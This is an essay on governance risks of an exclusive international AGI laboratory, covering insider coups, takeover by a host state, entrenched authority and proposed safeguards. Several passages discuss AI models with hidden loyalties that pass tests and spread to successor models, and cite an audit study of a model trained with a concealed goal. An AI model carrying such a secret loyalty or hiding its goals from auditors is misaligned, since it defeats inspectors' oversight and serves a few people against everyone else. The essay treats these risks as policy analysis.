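The laboratory could hold great power without causing a disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably argues that anyone who predicts a catastrophe from concentrated power should explain how the power becomes harmful and why nothing corrects it. An exclusive laboratory could become harmful in three main ways: insiders could seize it, a member state could take it over, or it could lawfully become a permanent and oppressive world authority.

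### Seizure by insiders

*AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three ways advanced AI could help a small group take power: it could replace the people whose cooperation rulers need, have hidden loyalties, or give the group exclusive access to powerful capabilities.

Rulers have always needed soldiers to fight for them and officials to carry out their orders. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the coup collapsed within three days. AI soldiers and officials might not refuse. At the laboratory, a director who wanted to misuse a model would at first need engineers to run it, guards to keep inspectors out and managers to falsify the records. If the plot needs 1,000 people and each independently has a 1% chance of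 exposing it, it will almost certainly be exposed. If AI cuts the number to 20, the chance of exposure falls to 18%.

Someone with access to the training process could, without the director's involvement, make a model secretly serve one person while it behaved normally in tests. A contractor could also supply a model that already had such a loyalty. If the model then helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. With an exclusive laboratory, one corrupted model could end up in every member's ministries and armed forces, whereas if several companies built advanced AI, several would have to make the same mistake for a hidden loyalty to spread through most of the world's systems.

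Members would have a strong reason to look for such a loyalty, since any of them might be its victim, but their inspectors would need access to a model's weights and training data to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers and their colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and had four teams investigate it. The three teams that could study the weights and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. Even access to the weights and training data might not be enough, because a skilled plotter would probably hide a loyalty better than the researchers hid the goal.

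The treaty would deliberately give the laboratory exclusive access to the most advanced AI. Within the laboratory, that access could narrow further to a few executives able to run the newest model with its safeguards removed. They could ask it to plan a cyberattack or find compromising material on officials, while the member states' security services would have only older models for defense.

The laboratory would still have no army. Davidson and colleagues describe three routes to power: building a new military force, taking over an existing one, and dismantling political checks from within. A director would find it hard to build robot soldiers unnoticed, and easier to use AI that member states had already put into their own forces. States could reduce this risk by keeping the laboratory's models out of weapons and military command, but they would be reluctant to if they feared an enemy with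 better AI.

### Takeover by a member state

A government that hosts the machines could seize them by force. It could also take control gradually by replacing its own representatives with loyalists and pressing the contractor to obey them. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that if one member becomes more authoritarian, the others can oppose it. Under the Intelsat for AGI proposal, the other members could do so only on major decisions.

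Shared benefits give the dominant member some reason to keep the agreement. Suppose it is entitled to 52% of the gains and would lose only that share if it tried to take everything and failed. It would then profit from trying only if its chance of success were above 52%. The risk of sanctions or war would raise that threshold. However, a president who wanted personal power might care little about the country's share. As the AI improved, the dominant member would also become more likely to succeed and its partners less able to punish it, so the temptation to break the agreement would grow.

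The present American leadership does not seem eager for partners. In September 2026 President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). He also said the country could put guardrails in place, so he has not ruled out some limits. But a leader who thinks the winner takes everything would probably fear that a partner's veto could make the country lose.

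### A lawful authority that nobody can remove

The laboratory could become oppressive without anyone breaking the treaty, because each expansion of its power could be approved by a proper vote. Its inspectors might widen their searches as training became cheaper, and governments that had come to depend on its AI might accept its conditions on other matters.

The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* points out that people harmed by a world government's policies could not escape them by moving to another country. It also predicts that voters would know even less about a world government than they know about their own. An exclusive laboratory would have a much narrower job than a government, since it would not collect taxes or run schools. But a company that disagreed with the laboratory's ruling on what counted as advanced AI could not escape it by moving abroad either.

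In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) considered how long an extreme dictatorship could last. He gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand (extract on the blog Econlib, 2008). Elsewhere in the chapter, he lowered the figure to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25% if only one was left. Caplan admitted that this was guesswork, but the difference shows how much he thought the risk depended on having more than one country. He warned that people who turn to world government to prevent other catastrophes could be helping to bring about lasting totalitarianism.

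Caplan argued earlier, on Econlib (2005), that whether totalitarian rule lasts depends on succession. Stalin's and Mao's successors abandoned much of what they had built. A totalitarian state can try to keep its future leaders away from foreign ideas, but isolation makes it fall behind freer countries while they exist. AI might remove both problems for a dictator. He could leave instructions for AI systems to follow indefinitely without deviating, and a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI would leave no rival for his state to fall behind.

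The essay *Stable totalitarianism* is more reassuring, because the path it describes has several unlikely steps. A regime would have to dominate much of the world, by conquest or by capturing a great power or a world government, and then entrench itself. An exclusive laboratory would make the first step easier, because one organisation would already hold the most powerful technology. A ban with no exemptions would need many of the same inspectors, who might also abuse their authority, but they would not have a superintelligence to enforce it.

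### Would one company or one state be worse?

Supporters of a joint laboratory reply that power may become concentrated anyway. If one company wins the race, MacAskill and Hadshar expect its AI to obey either the chief executive or the company's own governance. Company boards were not designed to restrain a ruler, and a chief executive with superintelligent help might outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. Even if the board kept control, the largest shareholders would govern the world.

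They also think a company is less likely than a government to get that far, because the company's own government has far more force and could step in. Such an intervention would produce a hasty national project with no foreign partners to object. A planned international project looks better than that. Bostrom similarly thought that a singleton created in advance might share benefits more fairly than one founded by whoever won.

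AI is not under broad public control today either. Austin (2026) complains in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a handful of executives and officials make the important decisions in private meetings. On dw2, David Wood calls the danger from the few people who control near-AGI systems the "Oligarch Control Problem". He thinks it naive to expect these people to keep one another in check, because one of them might strike first for fear that another was about to gain a brief, decisive advantage.

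This is a good reply if the race will have a single winner. If several developers would otherwise have stayed close together, the laboratory would create the monopoly that its supporters want to make safer. Suppose there is a 50% chance that competition produces one dominant winner, and a 40% chance that such a winner becomes a tyrant. Competition then carries a 20% risk of tyranny by this route. If the laboratory were certain to become dominant, its own risk of becoming a tyrant would have to be below 20%, less than half that of a dominant winner of the race.

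### Would members keep the checks in place?

Forethought's plan gives two reasons to trust a coalition of democracies. The first is that each member will demand checks because it fears domination by the others. The second is that few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want this than one leader chosen at random.

The second reason holds only if the median leader makes the decisions. If each of nine leaders independently had a 10% chance of wanting authoritarian power, the chance that at least five did would be about 0.09%, but the chance that at least one did would be 61%. Under Forethought's rules, the American president would make most of the decisions, and the risk for those would be 10%. The same political trends might also influence all nine leaders, so their chances would not be independent. Leaders who respected democracy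 at home could still agree to dominate everyone else.

Mutual suspicion can also fade in an emergency. On 12 September 2001, the day after the attacks on New York and Washington, NATO's members invoked their mutual defence clause for the first time. Two days later the US Congress authorised the president to use force against those responsible. Only one member of Congress voted against the law, which had no expiry date. It was still in force more than twenty years later, and presidents had used it against groups that played no part in the attacks. Suspicion among the allies had returned by early 2003, when France and Germany opposed the invasion of Iraq. Eighteen months of unusual trust could be long enough for an AI laboratory's members to make an irreversible mistake. If they learned that a hostile state was close to superintelligence, they might let the director suspend inspections and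 use every available chip, and later find that they could not reverse the decision.

Checks may also weaken as AI replaces the staff, because a court or board relies on engineers and guards to carry out its orders and on employees to tell it what is going on. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), about a possible American government project, proposes protections for such people. Staff could raise safety concerns anonymously through a representative, in a process that had to resolve the dispute rather than just record it. Internal auditors would examine how managers handled risks, and a separate team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe. A board of technical experts would have legal power to forbid training a new model or expanding the capabilities of existing AI systems.

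An international laboratory might protect dissenters better than a national one, because an employee threatened by one government could report to another. But these protections would do little good if AI had replaced nearly all the employees. The board could reserve certain jobs for people, such as approving changes to a model's training or controlling entry to the data centres. This would slow the work somewhat, and members would be under most pressure to abandon the rule during a race with a secret rival.

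AI staff could also strengthen the checks. Nobody can bribe a model or threaten its family, and a model that reliably refused illegal orders would do so in every copy. With human guards, a conspirator needs to win over only some of them. But one successful change to the model's training could corrupt all the copies at once, so control over retraining would matter more than control over any group of employees.

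### What should the AI refuse to do?

Forethought's draft treaty would let members restrict the rules an AI is trained to follow, for example to prevent it from being loyal to any single country or person. This would help against a disloyal director or an ambitious host, but it would not stop the AI from serving a group, such as six founders who agree to exploit everyone else. An AI that always obeyed the laboratory's lawful board would help the board oppress people by legal means.

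To prevent its controllers from jointly misusing the AI, the treaty would have to list things the AI must not do even on a unanimous order, such as helping to cancel elections, hide information from inspectors or defy a court. But the AI might misjudge an order and refuse a legitimate one. The treaty could limit the harm by having the AI refuse forbidden orders but never resist being corrected or switched off, so that people could retrain a model that refused too much. Anyone able to retrain it could also remove the refusals, so several members would have to approve each change.

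Davidson and colleagues also recommend publishing the rules that AI systems follow. Outsiders could then see whether the rules favoured anyone, and compare them with what the AI did. Publishing them is easy and reveals few technical secrets, but a hidden loyalty would not appear in the rules. To find one, inspectors would have to follow the training from the data to the finished model, and check that the laboratory was running the model they had examined.

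### Access, expiry dates and courts

They also recommend giving several independent parties access to the strongest capabilities, so that no small group has an overwhelming advantage. In an international laboratory, these parties could include the members' governments and parliaments, the inspectors and a court. A judge with a capable model could search millions of records for signs of a plot. But the director could cut off access when the judge needed it, unless the model ran on protected machines in another country. Each extra site would give thieves another target. That risk seems worth taking to give a few overseers access, but not every member's army, since that would spread the capability the treaty exists to contain.

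MacAskill and Hadshar want the project's first arrangements to expire rather than become permanent, because designing a good world government is very hard and people may do it better later, with the help of AI. They also want to fix each country's share of the votes. Under one person, one vote, a country could take over after AGI by multiplying its population with digital citizens, or with artificial wombs and robots to raise the children. But fixed shares could become badly unfair as real populations changed, which is another reason to renegotiate them.

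Forethought allows five years after AGI for agreeing permanent terms. If an intelligence explosion took only one of those years, the strongest member could spend the other four writing terms that nobody else could refuse. It would be safer to make the first arrangements expire before AGI, when the laboratory reached an agreed level of capability.

What happens at expiry matters at least as much as the date. If the old terms continue until everyone agrees on new ones, as they did at Intelsat, the member those terms favour can gain by delaying. If the laboratory's right to train and release models lapses instead, that member needs an agreement as much as the others do. Even a lapse might not be enough, because members could keep renewing the old terms. In 2001, Congress passed the US Patriot Act's expanded power to collect business records, which was due to expire at the end of 2005, and kept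 renewing it until March 2020.

A court could decide whether the laboratory had broken its rules or kept its powers too long. It would have to act faster than the tribunal that ruled for José Bustani only after he had lost his job. Judges could serve single long terms, so they wouldn't need a government's support for reappointment. The court would also need its own way to enforce its rulings. For example, the machines could require regular permission from the court as well as from the members, but this would make the court a target for bribery and threats.

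### Citizens' assemblies

All of these safeguards depend on officials that governments choose. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), an essay by Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent all of humanity and be independent of both governments and AI companies. Such assemblies consist of ordinary people, selected by lot to resemble the wider population, who hear evidence and make recommendations.

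Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a "stag hunt", in which hunters must all cooperate to catch a stag but each can catch a hare alone. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 1, and a hunter who stays for the stag gets nothing if the partner leaves. Cooperating is then worthwhile if the hunter thinks the partner is more than 25% likely to stay. If the hare were worth 3, the threshold would be 75%. Landemore and Tang conclude that countries need assurance about one another more than they need a single world power. Inspectors could provide the facts, and the assembly would be a witness all sides could believe.

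The argument that countries will cooperate if they trust each other supports supervised developers more than an exclusive laboratory. It fails if a government would rather win alone than cooperate. A country that expects to dominate the world by winning would stop cooperating even if it trusted its partners completely.

A laboratory could use an assembly of randomly chosen citizens to choose its AI's values or decide whether to renew its mandate. Governments have plenty of experience with smaller versions. Landemore (2023) cites an OECD count of nearly 600 cases in which such assemblies studied an issue and recommended policies. Members are hard to bribe in advance because nobody knows who they will be, and they have no careers in the laboratory to protect.

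A global assembly would take years to organise properly. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), Landemore suggested starting with a worldwide consultation through existing chatbots, then holding online discussions between people, then local and national assemblies leading to a global one. She acknowledged that the first stage would have limited legitimacy, that AI models tend to flatten cultural differences, and that a few companies would control the models. No court could enforce the resulting principles, but she hoped they would gain influence slowly, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did. Within a few years, though, the laboratory might become too powerful to influence.

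*What an AI Citizens Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) argues that assemblies are poorly suited to diagnosing technical incidents, and that emergencies often need a quicker response. Discussing an incident openly could also reveal dangerous information. An assembly should therefore not make the urgent decision of whether to shut down a model that is behaving strangely, but it could spend several months deciding whether the laboratory should keep its monopoly for another five years. The treaty would have to make that decision binding. The assembly would also need advisers and AI models that the laboratory did not supply, so that the laboratory could not steer the decision.
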